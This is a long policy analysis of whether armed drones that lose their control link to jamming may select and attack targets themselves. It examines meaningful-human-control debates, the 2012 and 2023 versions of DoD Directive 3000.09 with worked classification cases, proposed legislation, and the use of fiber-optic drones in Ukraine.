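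The group expects many mistakes because modern recognition software learns from examples and can fail without warning on scenes unlike them. It cites Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven's early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, so it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the program added images from there. An operator may notice that results look strange, but a drone can't if its software assigns equal confidence to good and bad results.

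The group also doubts that supervision works well even with a perfect link. Its main example is the second time in the 2003 Iraq war that a U.S. Patriot air defense battery shot down a friendly aircraft. After the first accident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. He either didn't know it would do this or forgot under pressure. The Patriot system changed modes on a person's order, but a drone programmed to treat a lost link as permission to fire would do so without any order.

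The proposed law would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive this when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. According to the group, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and extra time helps little after about seven. Some of the research it cites is on drivers of automated cars, whose task is easier than deciding whether a truck is military. The group also says that a Patriot operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override the machine, which makes five seconds look short. The group presents five seconds as a minimum and also wants better training and displays.

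The proposal has no separate rule for a lost link. A drone that waited five seconds for a reply it couldn't receive, and then fired, would meet the five-second requirement but defeat its purpose. The group says it wants human approval to be the default and full autonomy an exception that someone must justify, so a cut-off drone would presumably need a waiver before it could attack a new target. A commander who expected jamming could seek that waiver before takeoff. The strike could then still go ahead, though the law would have made the decision deliberate and visible to Congress.

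### Control over the use of force

The legal argument starts from duties that the law of armed conflict places on people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must also judge proportionality, which is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The facts behind both judgments can change after launch, for example if a bus stops beside the targeted missile launcher. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, as saying that under this law the person who delivers the weapon should make the final judgment of proportionality.

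Kathleen Lawand, who led the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2018 that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans." The committee, which promotes this body of law, has also questioned whether control during a weapon's development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks a target. A drone that selects its own target after jamming cuts its link raises this question, because its operator can no longer control it.

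Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, want a treaty requiring meaningful human control. Fortune (2023) reports their argument that autonomous weapons lack the judgment to tell civilians from legitimate targets, and that they make war more likely by making it seem less risky. They regard leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm as "digital dehumanization". This last objection would still apply if the software made fewer targeting mistakes than people do.

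What the treaty would mean for a jammed drone depends on how it defines control. DiNapoli compares four definitions:

- The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, asked in 2014 for a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack.
- Article 36, a British campaign group, asked in 2016 for "a potential for timely intervention".
- The Red Cross asked in 2017 for human supervision and an ability to intervene, along with limits on targets, area and time.
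- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked in 2015 for informed decisions by operators, tested weapons and proper training. It did not ask for an ability to intervene.

The first three definitions would bar a drone that has lost its link from attacking targets it selects itself, at least until contact returns. Read strictly, they would also count against letting the drone finish an attack on a target a person chose, since nobody can call it off. The CNAS definition could allow both if the operator knew enough at launch.

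DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer writing in July 2026, supports meaningful human control but rejects a requirement that people be able to intervene. He considers control generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, operating it or overseeing it, and if they do less of one, they must do more of another. He compares this to a father in a park who lets his four-year-old walk out of sight around a bend because he has taught her to stop at the road, but who takes her hand when they reach it.

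The comparison is less reassuring for drones under jamming. The control link tends to fail close to the target, where an operator would want to take over, much as the father does at the road. DiNapoli's example of oversight is a person who supervises a swarm and corrects it when some drones go wrong, which requires immediate feedback. With the link down, nearly all the control has to come from design, testing and instructions given before launch. By DiNapoli's rule, these would need to be very good, and CODE's published tests, which used virtual targets, fall far short of showing that they are.

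DiNapoli also argues that an intervention requirement conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 have defensive weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous modes. That counts against requiring someone to be able to stop every shot. But he notes that operators of these defenses can shut them down after a mistake, even if they are too late to prevent the first one. An operator who has lost the link to a drone can't prevent the first mistake or shut the drone down afterward.

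Cook thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is useless, and possibly harmful, until someone says what it requires in practice. The disagreement between DiNapoli and the Red Cross supports his view, because both endorse human control but could reach opposite conclusions about the same jammed drone.

Governments have avoided settling whether a weapon that loses its link must withhold force. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) reports that states in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that "human responsibility" for the use of force must be retained. That is a much weaker requirement than human control, because a commander can be held responsible for a drone that nobody can contact.

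After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text will restrict jammed drones if it requires an ability to intervene, even if it never mentions jamming, but it may hardly affect them if it repeats the 2019 language on responsibility.

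### When the jammer decides

A drone might need a person's approval for each attack on a new target while its link works, but be allowed to attack on its own if the link fails. Within range of its jammers, the enemy then has a lot of influence over which rule applies. By jamming the link, it can remove the human approval that the commander wanted.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, cites a British armed forces minister who argued that there "must be a human in the loop" but that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." If "when required" means when the link is jammed, the enemy can influence when the human is removed.

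Losing the link also doesn't make the truck below the drone any more likely to be military. It doesn't even show that an enemy is present, since hills, friendly jammers and other drones' signals break links too. Software that was too unreliable to attack without approval before the link dropped is no more reliable afterward. Supporters of autonomy can reply that approval is worth having when it's easy to get, but may not be worth losing the mission for. That's a fair answer, and the dispute then becomes how many bad strikes a commander will accept in exchange for how many good ones.

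An enemy can make cut-off drones attack wrong targets more often than testing suggested. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them on wrong targets, and an operator with a working link would catch all 50. If the link fails at random in 300 of these cases, cut-off drones will attack about 15 wrong targets, or one in 20. If the enemy instead puts its jammers beside decoys that fool the software, all 50 wrong targets could be among the 300, or one in six, even though the software makes no more mistakes overall.

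Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how an enemy's intelligence service, if capable enough, could study a weapon's software and learn what fools it, as researchers did when they made a vision system misread a stop sign by sticking tape on it. A human operator would often notice the trick, but jamming cuts the operator off from the weapon.

The enemy's incentives are mixed. Armies mostly jam to protect things they value, so many of the targets near a jammer will be real. If the drone attacked when it lost its link, jamming would protect those targets less well. The decoy example is the bad case, and how common it would be depends on how well the enemy understands the software.

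The best reply to the argument is that the commander chose how the drone behaves both with and without the link. Because commanders know that jamming is coming, Petraeus and his co-author want them to set geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for aborting, and to plan for lost communications. Breaking Defense (2026) carries a similar argument for building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that it doesn't have to stop and ask for human input at a crucial moment. On this account, the enemy only determines which of two human plans the drone follows, just as an ambush can force a patrol onto its backup plan without giving the enemy command of the patrol.

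This reply answers the claim that the enemy "decides" in any full sense. If the commander allowed attacks only on a certain ship in a certain stretch of sea for the next 20 minutes, the jammer can't make the drone bomb a village, provided the drone's target recognition and navigation work. The reply's weakness is that a patrol on its backup plan includes people who can see when the plan no longer fits, while the drone has to determine alone whether the object in front of it matches the target description its commander approved. The wider the commander's limits on target, area and time, the more the argument about the jammer still applies.

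### The cost of holding fire

A drone that holds fire whenever it loses its link gives the enemy a cheap defense. Jajcay's team lost 31 percent of its sorties to jamming, and under a general rule against attacking without a link, some such losses would continue even if the drones had software that could complete the attack. The enemy would also have a reason to buy more jammers. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that commanders will accept responsibility for autonomous systems despite the risks, because they will need these systems to survive and win.

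Holding fire can lead to deaths as well as failed missions. If a jammed drone doesn't strike a rocket launcher, the launcher may fire on a town an hour later. Those who want the drone to hold fire can't dismiss this risk by pointing to the danger of a mistaken strike, because people may die either way.

The Lieber Institute raises a different objection, that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. It argues that operators who approve a machine's targets in seconds aren't exercising judgment, and that their approval only makes the machine's choices look human. This is a serious problem for hurried approvals and for a veto that operators can't use once the link is lost. It is a weaker objection to a rule of holding fire, because that rule still works under jamming, though the mission may fail.

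Opponents of autonomous strikes can narrow the rule so that jamming stops fewer missions. A jammed drone can still scout and report back later and, if the rule allows it, finish an attack on a target that a person chose. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* would vary the rule by place. In a dense city such as Tehran, drones would operate under "weapons hold", which means a person must authorize each attack, so a drone without a link couldn't attack at all. Ramos's exception for the open ocean fits the same approach. The rule would then mainly restrict missions near civilians, where a mistake would do the most harm. But varying the rule by place also gives an enemy a reason to put its launchers in towns, with jammers beside them.

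DiNapoli answers the general complaint about military disadvantage by pointing out that it would count against any restraint in war. The ban on chemical weapons puts a military at a disadvantage, and so does the duty to treat prisoners humanely. The comparison is easier to accept when both sides follow the rule. A country that holds fire alone bears all of the disadvantage while its enemy keeps attacking through the jamming. The case for restraint would therefore be stronger under a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia have both resisted.

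## What DoD Directive 3000.09 allows when communications fail

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, has no general rule that a drone must hold fire when it loses its link. Permission to attack depends mainly on whether a person selected the target. If an operator did, the drone may finish the attack after losing contact. If nobody did, the department can still allow the attack, but three senior officials normally have to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

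Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which had a sentence about lost communications. Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which has no such sentence. Both are department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking Congress. They also bind only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch pointed out in a February 2023 review that the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, is not bound by them.

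### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Both versions of the directive define an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, a drone whose software can pick targets, but whose owners never intend to use it that way, arguably fits both.

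A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time its fire, and steer itself onto the target in the final approach.

The 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" that a weapon is to engage a target, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to picking the target out. On a strict reading, the new wording makes it harder to deny that a drone is selecting a target when it finds one it had lost. But both versions allow software in a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, so the change probably makes little practical difference.

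The standard for the human role is also the same in both versions, which require designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. Neither version defines "appropriate" or specifies whether operators can exercise all of that judgment before launch. Noah Tan notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) that in 2016 the U.S. mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

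### The 2012 sentence on lost communications

The 2012 directive listed three kinds of weapon that could go through the department's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle under human supervision and don't target people
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which includes some forms of electronic attack

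Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms also had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications," they would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The word "degraded" extended this requirement to patchy jamming as well as complete loss of the link. A drone could still finish an attack on a target its operator had chosen. Because the requirement applied to the weapon's design, ordering troops not to use a drone's target-finding software would not have met it.

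The directive's sentence on lost communications determined which drones could skip senior review. It did not ban drones that search for targets after losing contact, although it looks like a ban when read alone. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could still approve weapons outside the list of those exempt from review, but they had to do so before formal development and again before fielding.

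### What changed in 2023

The 2023 directive drops the sentence and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no modes of operation "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system."

The Pentagon does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, calling the new version "not a major policy change." Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, reviewed the directive line by line but covered only the most significant changes, and didn't comment on this one. Human Rights Watch attended a briefing where an unnamed Pentagon official explained several other edits, but its review doesn't discuss the deleted sentence either.

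The most likely explanation is that the drafters thought it redundant. A drone that waits for approval while its link works, but selects and attacks targets by itself when the link fails, has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under the new wording too. The new wording also covers weapons on crewed aircraft and ships, and autonomous modes unrelated to jamming.

But the two rules aren't equivalent, because the old one concerned what a drone's design would let it do after losing contact and the new one concerns what people intend. This could matter for an example in Tan's article, the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the U.S. defense company Anduril. The drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Tan thinks they could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures but says they are reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons. Anduril's chief executive said in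 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

Suppose a drone like this needs a person's approval only because of a software setting and the unit's procedures. The 2012 text required its designers to make sure that it wouldn't start choosing targets when the link failed. Under the 2023 text, the program office could argue that the drone needs no senior review because nobody intends it to work autonomously. A flow chart in the new directive makes this argument easier, because one of its questions is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system."

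Other parts of the directive limit the harm from the deletion. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would take it outside the exemptions. All these weapons must also undergo realistic testing against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and a good test would include jamming. The deletion therefore matters most for drones that already carry target-selection software their owners have promised not to use.

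### What the 2023 text requires of a cut-off weapon

The 2023 text doesn't mention lost communications, but its rule on the time and place of engagements affects what a weapon may do without a link. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must terminate the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. A drone with no link can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement if it can't meet the constraints.

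The 2012 version was looser because it covered time but not area, and it called for the weapon to "seek" input rather than obtain it. Scharre interprets the new wording as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

Losing the link doesn't trigger this rule. Suppose a commander gives a drone 30 minutes to attack within a 5 km by 5 km square, and jamming cuts the link after 10 minutes. This rule would allow the drone to continue inside the square for the remaining 20 minutes. It must stop when the time runs out or if it can't complete the attack without leaving the square. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander could approve attacks across a whole province for a whole day if the weapon's approval covered such use.

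The text also does not define "engagement". If an engagement starts only when the drone begins its attack, the limits might not cover the search beforehand. Scharre's broader reading makes more sense, because a time limit on the last few seconds of flight would hardly restrict a weapon that searches for hours.

If a commander intends a drone to attack only while someone can watch it, a working link counts as one of the directive's other constraints, and the drone must end its attack if it loses the link. The directive therefore allows commanders to adopt the rule that opponents of autonomous strikes want, but doesn't require them to.

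One definition in the directive counts against a general duty to hold fire. The directive requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it says can result from causes including jamming, spoofing and "communications degradation." In 2023 the department added that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets." Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be right when a weapon would otherwise operate without meaningful human control.

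Another passage in the 2023 directive favors restraint by applying the department's AI principles to weapons. These principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which operators can't do when they have lost contact with a drone. A drone designed to monitor itself and stop when something goes wrong may not detect the error. For example, software that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier may not detect anything unusual.

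### When supervision depends on the link

The 2023 directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. These include weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and weapons that defend drones and crewless boats. They may select and engage only "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. It counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, so a weapon that operators can't stop when the link is jammed doesn't seem to fit the definition. This seems true even if the weapon was built for supervision and loses it only temporarily, because the definition requires that operators be able to intervene during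 a failure.

The 2023 revision of the directive made this problem more likely. Scharre explains that the old version required people to be in the same place as a supervised weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location. People may be able to supervise these weapons only through communications links, and the directive doesn't specify what the weapons should do if those links fail.

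### Drones that a pilot steers all the way

The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. The 2012 version had the same exclusion.

The directive's exclusion for manually guided munitions seems to cover a single-use drone that a pilot steers into its target through a fiber-optic cable. Jammers can't break the cable connection, and the pilot makes every decision until impact. The exclusion depends more on manual guidance than on the wire, so it would arguably also cover a simple FPV drone under radio control. It is less likely to cover a reusable drone that drops bombs, because that drone is a remotely operated platform rather than a munition.

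The exclusion no longer applies if the drone can take over from its pilot, because the drone is then not a purely manual munition. Suppose the cable snaps 300 meters from a truck and software completes the attack. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon if the software can attack only the truck the pilot chose, and an autonomous weapon if it can choose another. A company that adds this kind of backup to a fiber-optic drone could turn a weapon outside the directive into one that needs the approval of three senior officials.

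### Five drones under both texts

Suppose an operator has selected a convoy of four military trucks as an armed drone's target, and jamming cuts the drone's link on the way. The drone isn't defending a base or vehicle. How the directive classifies it depends on what its owners intend it to do after it loses the link.

| After losing its link, the drone... | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| returns to its launch point | No senior review | No senior review |
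| strikes coordinates that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| finishes homing on a truck that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| finds the same convoy again and attacks it | Probably semi-autonomous, but "specific target group" had no definition | Semi-autonomous if the convoy is still a discrete group; unclear if it has scattered |
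| hunts for any truck of the same type | Fails the lost-communications condition; senior review | Autonomous; senior review |

Returning raises no difficulty, because the drone uses no force. The directive doesn't mention coordinates, but if the operator chose the target there, the drone isn't selecting a target when it strikes them. If the trucks have driven off, the drone may hit an empty road or somebody else's car, but that wouldn't make it autonomous.

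Both texts are fairly clear about the drone that is already homing on a truck. They list terminal guidance among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as an operator keeps control over target selection. Tan mentions that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a U.S. one-way attack drone, could pursue a selected target even after losing their data connection. The operator's selection of the target still counts after the link fails, even though the operator can no longer cancel it.

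The convoy is the hardest case. The 2023 text defines a specific target group as a discrete group, "such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft" or a particular tank formation, so a particular convoy would seem to qualify. But in an example Tan gives, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it, and the tanks have separated to find cover by the time the drones arrive. Tan thinks it's uncertain whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and says such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

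It quickly gets harder for a drone to find the convoy its operator selected. A convoy driving at 40 km/h can go about 1.3 km in two minutes, so it must be somewhere in a circle of about 5.6 square kilometers. After 20 minutes it could be 13 km away, and the circle covers about 560 square kilometers. If the region has one similar convoy per 200 square kilometers, the small circle would contain an average of about 0.03 similar convoys and the large one nearly three. Roads would reduce these areas, but the drone would still have to work out which convoy its operator meant.

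The directive's rule on "fire and forget" munitions, which find their target after launch, offers a partial answer. These munitions count as semi-autonomous if troops use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone that looks for the convoy again on the same stretch of road after two minutes is close to this model, but one that searches a whole district for half an hour isn't. The rule on the commander's intentions also helps with Tan's scattered tanks. If the commander approved an attack on a formation that has since broken up, a cautious reading would require the drones to end the attack or ask for input, though they would first have to detect the change.

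Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that all trucks of one model in a valley were a specific target group, and that the operator had selected them by naming the model. The 2023 text rules this out by stating that a type of target is not a specific target group. Scharre, who says the old term caused considerable confusion, calls this the most significant clarification in the directive.

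### An armed drone with CODE software

CODE is software, not a weapon, so the directive would apply to any armed drone that carried it. DARPA's tests probably needed no senior review, because the 2012 directive did not cover unarmed drones.

An armed version is classified by what it may attack once its link fails. If it holds fire, or attacks only the particular targets its commander picked before launch, it is semi-autonomous. If it may also attack new targets that fit the commander's instructions, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review, even if it can use that mode only under jamming.

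DARPA's videos show how small the difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon can be. The order to Disco Group is to destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside a box on the map, which names a type of target in an area, not a discrete group. The operator's later approval of the strike on the SA-12 would keep an armed version semi-autonomous. Without that approval, an armed version with the same order and software would be an autonomous weapon.

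The drones in the other video are allowed to attack a pop-up target without first getting approval. They would count as autonomous with or without a communications link, because a commander who can only veto an attack hasn't selected the target.

The exemption for weapons that defend drones covers only operator-supervised weapons. It therefore doesn't cover a team of drones that attacks a missile battery after losing contact with its commander, even if the attack counts as self-defense. Scharre notes that this exemption isn't limited to local defense against sudden or mass attacks, as it is when the weapon protects a base or crewed vehicle.

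Updates to an approved CODE drone could also trigger a new review. The 2023 directive requires one if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. CODE's open architecture makes it easy for companies to add behaviors, so such changes could be frequent. Heavier jamming than the reviewers expected might by itself require a new review if it changed how the drone would be used.

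### Senior review and the urgent-need waiver

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development begins after preliminary design, so early research comes before the first review. Fielding includes putting prototypes into operational use, so the Pentagon can't avoid the second review by quickly buying a drone as a prototype.

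In the first review, officials check that the weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also look at the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence of the weapon's readiness, including that it has been tested under realistic conditions, that its operators are trained and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. For a drone that searches for targets while jammed, officials would have to ask at this stage how often it attacks the wrong thing.

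The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." The 2012 directive used "and" to join the three reviewing officials who could request a waiver. The 2023 version uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can request it without the others' agreement. Heavy enemy jamming during a war is an obvious reason to claim urgent need, so the waiver could matter most for the drones in this dispute.

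The 2023 waiver also no longer expressly preserves the legal review, as the 2012 waiver did. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because another section of the new directive requires legal reviews for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The waiver doesn't cover that section or the rule about staying within time and area limits. A drone with an urgent-need waiver must still follow both, but the three senior officials wouldn't check that it does.

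Human Rights Watch considers the waiver a significant loophole. It also criticizes the change from measures that "ensure" a weapon works as expected to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. It is also more realistic about testing, since no set of trials can guarantee how a drone will behave under every kind of jamming. But how strict the new standard is depends on the officials who decide what counts as "sufficient confidence".

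Human Rights Watch also objects that the department removed several references to "control". The Pentagon official at the briefing said this was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch's example is the old phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," which refers to an enemy taking over the weapon and has little to do with a drone that loses its link. The complaint is stronger when applied to the directive as a whole, which asks for human judgment but doesn't require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch.

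Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were more favorable and thought the revision made the process easier to follow without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Horowitz said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon thus describe the policy similarly but disagree about whether some weapons should be banned.

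### What is known about reviews

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch also cites a Congressional Research Service report, updated in November 2022, that found no weapon was known to have gone through such a review.

In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Defense Department spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon. The department was still disclosing little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have reviewed, approved or rejected a drone that selects targets under jamming, or whether the deputy secretary has waived a review.

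The lack of reviews up to 2019 doesn't show whether the policy worked. Lawfare reports that some department leaders saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. Program offices may have kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid it, in which case the directive limited autonomy even without a review. They may also have been lenient in classifying borderline weapons as exempt. The public record doesn't show which happened. Since 2023 the department has had to document why a weapon is exempt, which makes it less likely that a required review is missed but doesn't make the reasons public.

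Tan takes the directive to mean that the U.S. military doesn't currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. He found no reports to the contrary, but adds that the department has never directly said it doesn't authorize them. The directive's text supports a weaker conclusion, that such weapons need approval or a waiver, and outsiders might never hear about either.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This may describe what the military does, but the directive doesn't require it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further input from an operator, and it lets officials approve such weapons.

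### Whether the 2023 directive still stands

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it, until September 3, and required him to review the directive every year. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version.

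The memorandum could support either looser or tighter limits on jammed drones. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a lighter senior review. But it also requires AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Taken literally, this counts against letting a drone choose targets after it loses contact, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The department could avoid this result by treating limits set before launch as enough control.

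Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried update to the directive would weaken testing or human judgment. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians. The United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. An enemy could cause such an incident by combining jamming with decoys.

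Tan wants the update to show how the definitions apply to current weapons and to difficult groups such as his scattered tanks. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, question how much definitions can settle. They argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that autonomy is a spectrum that depends on both technology and how people choose to use it. That fits the convoy example, where two minutes and 20 minutes differ only in degree. But officials still need a line somewhere on the spectrum to decide whether a given drone needs senior review.

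Hegseth has reorganized the offices that buy and use drones. He created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, a memo set near-term deadlines for setting up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the published directive, neither the manager nor the command replaces the senior officials who review autonomous weapons.

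Congress may put parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee defense bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The bill would also require supervision by human operators, ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong rules in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

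The Senate wording could be stricter on jammed drones than either version of the directive. If the methods for intervention have to work throughout a mission, a drone that has lost its link couldn't attack targets it selects itself, even with senior approval. If the drone only needs to have those methods at takeoff, the bill would change much less. The Senate committee would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office make sure that autonomous weapons work against an adapting enemy, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

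## Whether jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy

Officials reviewing a drone that picks its own targets when jammed have to decide whether its benefits justify the risk. Those benefits look much smaller if the drone could have stayed in contact with a person despite the jamming. Ukraine is the best place to check whether drones can do this, because both armies there have spent years jamming each other's drones and looking for ways around it.

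### How many drones jamming stops

The often-repeated figure that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month comes from Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder*, published in May 2023 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They wrote that Russian interference with satellite navigation was "contributing to" these losses but didn't estimate its share. They based the total on interviews with three unnamed people, and it presumably also included drones that Russian troops shot down and drones that simply crashed.

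Some press coverage stated the claim more strongly. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* reported that Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons were downing all 10,000 drones.

The figure is also out of date. Molloy puts Ukraine's use of drones in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month. Many of these are single-use and are lost even when the mission succeeds, so a count of lost drones no longer shows much about jamming. The share of missions that jamming stops is a better measure. Jajcay's 31 percent covers only a single team with analog radios, and nobody appears to have published a figure for the whole Ukrainian army.

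Jamming is still a serious problem. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, finds that it can close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPV drones. But he also lists bad weather, small warheads and how easily troops can shoot the drones down as other limits on their use. Software that lets a drone continue without a link wouldn't solve any of those problems.

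### Optical fiber

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a glass thread about as thick as a hair while it flies. The pilot's commands and the drone's video travel through the thread as light, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. The drone also works in basements and behind hills, where radio fails. Some pilots land one near a road and watch through its camera until a vehicle passes.

Fiber-optic cable used to be too expensive for controlling drones. A manufacturer told Molloy that it built its first fiber drone in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000. Russian fiber drones appeared at the front in March 2024, and Ukraine had copied them a week later. By January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 km. Molloy also cites reports of 40 to 50 km, and of up to 65 km for some Russian drones.

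Both armies now use fiber drones in very large numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* cites Ukrainian defense ministry figures showing that the military received 374,000 through central contracts in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. In under four months of 2026, it received more than 92 percent of that total, or at least 86,000 a month. A Russian manufacturer put output at more than 50,000 a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025).

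Estimates of fiber's share of all drones vary a lot:

- Ukraine made 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. The 374,000 fiber drones would be about one in eight of these.
- Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives a figure closer to 15 percent for Ukraine in late 2025, and cites the researcher Rob Lee for 30 to 50 percent in some Russian units.
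- StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) has Ukraine ahead by April 2026, with 32 percent to Russia's 24 percent. It's a weaker source, but the jump in Ukrainian deliveries makes a change of lead plausible.
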